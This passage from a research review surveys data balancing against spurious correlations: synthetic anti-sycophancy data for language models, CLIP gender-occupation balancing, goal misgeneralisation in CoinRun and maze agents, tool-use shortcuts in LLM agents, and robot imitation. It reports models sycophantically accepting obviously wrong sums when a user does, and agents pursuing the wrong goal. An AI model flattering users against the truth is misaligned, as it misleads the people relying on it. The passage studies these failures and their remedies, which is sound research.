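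The effect was much larger on 2,500 obviously wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All four models tended to accept these sums when the user did, although the three larger ones almost always rejected them when the user gave no opinion. After the new training, those three rejected nearly all the sums whatever the user said. The smallest model began to accept every wrong sum. Wei and colleagues suggest that it had been guessing on the original claims, so the filter kept the claims it happened to guess correctly.

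They did not compare the new data with any rival method. A later paper, *Mitigating Sycophancy in Decoder-Only Transformer Architectures* (Wang, 2024), reports that synthetic data made GPT-4o more accurate and less sycophantic. Its test adds little evidence because it had only 100 questions, which gives a measured rate a margin of error of up to 10 points.

Large language models can also write balancing data for smaller ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) studies a task much like MultiNLI, where phrases such as "nobody is" in the second sentence reveal the label. A language model rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed while the phrase stayed. Mixing these pairs with an equal amount of original data raised the share of test pairs where the model labeled both versions correctly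 from 63.5% to 81.0%. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The same procedure generated the test pairs, which may inflate the result. The trained model was also a small classifier, so this is not evidence about large language models.

### Balancing the training data of CLIP

CLIP learns to give images and their captions similar representations. It can classify a picture by comparing it with any text, so it has no fixed set of classes to balance. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead removed correlations between perceived gender and a list of occupations.

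Let *s* be 1 if an example shows a woman and 0 otherwise, and let *y* be 1 if it concerns a certain occupation, such as pilot. The method gives each example a probability *q* of staying in the dataset, chosen so that

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\bigr| \le \epsilon_D \quad\text{and}\quad \bigl|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]\bigr| \le \epsilon_R$$

where *π* is the desired share of women and the two *ε* are small tolerances. If both tolerances are zero, women make up the same share *π* of the retained pilots as of all retained examples. The groups don't have to be equal in size, and the researchers could keep 90% of the data, far more than group subsampling keeps on the standard benchmarks.

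They trained over 150 models, each CLIP model on a billion image-text pairs. Balancing reduced CLIP's general tendency to prefer "man" to "woman" for pictures where gender was irrelevant, and it weakened the link between gender and occupation. The general tendency depended mainly on the last data used, even if that was only the final 10% of training. The link with occupations changed gradually with the time spent on balanced data, whether early or late in training. A short round of balanced fine-tuning would therefore correct the general preference for "man" much better than the link between gender and occupation.

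Trying to remove the correlation between gender and related items, such as computers and briefcases, further reduced the general preference for "man". But it also made balancing less effective against the link between gender and occupations, probably because the method couldn't satisfy all the constraints at once.

Balancing made CLIP better at image classification on average but worse at retrieval (finding the right caption for an image, or the reverse). The researchers traced both effects to a drop in the number of pictures of people after balancing. Classification benchmarks contain few people, while more than 40% of the examples in COCO, a common retrieval benchmark, involve them.

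The drawback disappeared in a second experiment with SigLIP, a newer model similar to CLIP. SigLIP was trained on 10 billion examples after a filter had removed captions that matched their images poorly.

| Measure | Unbalanced data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gender gap for any occupation, FairFace photographs | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| The same, UTKFace photographs | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| The same, MIAP photographs | 28.4 | 20.5 |
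| ImageNet accuracy without task-specific training | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| COCO, correct caption among the top five | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| COCO, correct image among the top five | 73.4 | 73.7 |

To measure the gender gap, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed the model a man and a woman and asked which one was, for example, the nurse. A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender 69% of the time, and a gap of 29.9 points means 65%. Balancing left much of the bias in place, and they recommend combining it with other measures. The second experiment changed the model, the filtering and the amount of training all at once, so we can't tell which change removed the drawback of balancing. Both experiments compare balanced with unbalanced data, and neither tests a more elaborate way of training CLIP.

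### Coins in random places

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward. CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere for testing, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent still plays competently but pursues the wrong goal.

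They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and doing so in more levels reduced them further.

This is far from equalising groups, since the coin was still at the end in 98% of levels. Waterbirds has a larger share of exceptions, at 5%, yet ordinary training does badly there. One likely reason is the absolute number of exceptions. If the agents trained on 100,000 levels, as in the standard setup, 2,000 of those levels were exceptions, which are much harder to memorise than 56 photographs of waterbirds on land. The game can also generate new exceptions, so balancing doesn't require discarding data.

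The raw success rate is a poor measure here because an agent often hits the coin by accident. In a replication named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, and a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Exceptions don't always need to cover every possible position either. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in one corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on the location until that region was quite large.

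The order of training may matter too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a certain colour and shape, then trained most of the agents on a second target. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. Adding varied levels only at the end of training might therefore leave an early shortcut partly in place, although Brown and Young didn't test balancing.

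### A fixed share of exceptions or adaptive training?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, made the comparison closest to balancing against group DRO. They used three maze games and called a level "distinguishing" if the intended goal and the shortcut led to different behaviour, for instance because the cheese was not in its usual corner. The simple method drew a fixed share *α* of distinguishing levels. The adaptive methods favoured levels where the agent had high regret, defined as

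$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where *V*(*π*; *θ*) is the average return of strategy *π* in level *θ*. Regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. Training on high-regret levels resembles group DRO with single levels instead of groups, and it doesn't require anyone to label the cue.

The researchers proved that training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal when *α*, the share of distinguishing levels, is small. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent that fails in every distinguishing level loses at most *α* on average, so training that stops within *α* of the best score can end with such an agent. Similarly, a classifier can fail on a small group and still have high average accuracy.

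With fixed sampling, agents learned the intended goal once distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in two games and 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, where fixed sampling needed 10%, every adaptive method worked at 1%. The strongest adaptive method also edited levels and used the exact best score for each. It was robust in all three games at every tested share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

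That result depends on a program that solves each level exactly, which is rarely available outside such games. The same method did worse than fixed sampling when it used estimated best scores in a game about collecting keys and opening chests. High scores rarely occurred by chance in that game's distinguishing levels, so the estimates were unreliable.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test equal groups. They tried shares of informative levels up to 10%, as well as 100%, but not 50%. A designer who knows the shortcut and can generate levels could simply raise the share to 10%. Adaptive training is more useful when nobody knows which levels are informative.

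### Language-model agents that call tools

Language models now also learn through reinforcement learning when to use tools such as web search. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues (not the SubpopBench team) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. They added an irrelevant tag to every factual question and to none of the mathematics problems. The classes were balanced, but two of the four groups, untagged factual questions and tagged mathematics problems, were empty.

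The agent learned to search when a problem had the tag. It searched on 40.1% of problems in a school mathematics test when they had a tag resembling an entry in a web index, compared with 0.9% without the tag. An agent trained without tags searched on 1.5% of the tagged problems.

Unequal groups did not always create a shortcut. Attaching tags that suggested computer code to the mathematics problems barely changed how often the agent ran code on the original kind of factual question. The researchers point out that the agent had improved at factual questions during training but not at mathematics, so it may form shortcuts only for tools it has learned to use well.

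Another, more elaborate remedy used a second language model to judge every tool call and deducted half a point from the agent for each unnecessary one. With this penalty, the search tags changed the search rate by at most 0.3 points. Applying the penalty doesn't require knowing about the tag, but it does require a reliable judge.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Robots often learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, which is closer to training a classifier than to reinforcement learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and of another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction with the camera at viewpoint A, it carried out the first.

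They argue that large robot datasets cause such errors because they combine many small collections, each with little variety. For two collections with no viewpoints or tasks in common, they measure the link between viewpoint and task by

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where *C* adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks within each collection, in bits. With one viewpoint and one task per collection, *C* is 0 and the link is 1. With 16 equally common viewpoints and 16 equally common tasks in each, *C* is 16 and the link is 0.2.

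The formula overstates the effect of variety because it divides the shared information by the total variety. The viewpoint still shows which collection an example came from, and so which half of the tasks is possible. Only overlap between the collections can remove that information, so overlap is the closer equivalent of group balancing. In the experiments, both variety and overlap reduced shortcut learning.

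*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf in one of two ways, depending on whether another book lay on top. Both ways were equally common in the demonstrations, but each mostly appeared with its own background colour. A method called Cupid traced the failures to demonstrations with the usual pairing of horizontal pulling and a white background, and rebalancing the data on that basis led to a success rate of 84%. A competing method, Demo-SCORE, wrongly attributed the failures to the book on top, the core feature. Both methods choose which demonstrations to keep, so the experiment doesn't compare balancing with a robust training method.
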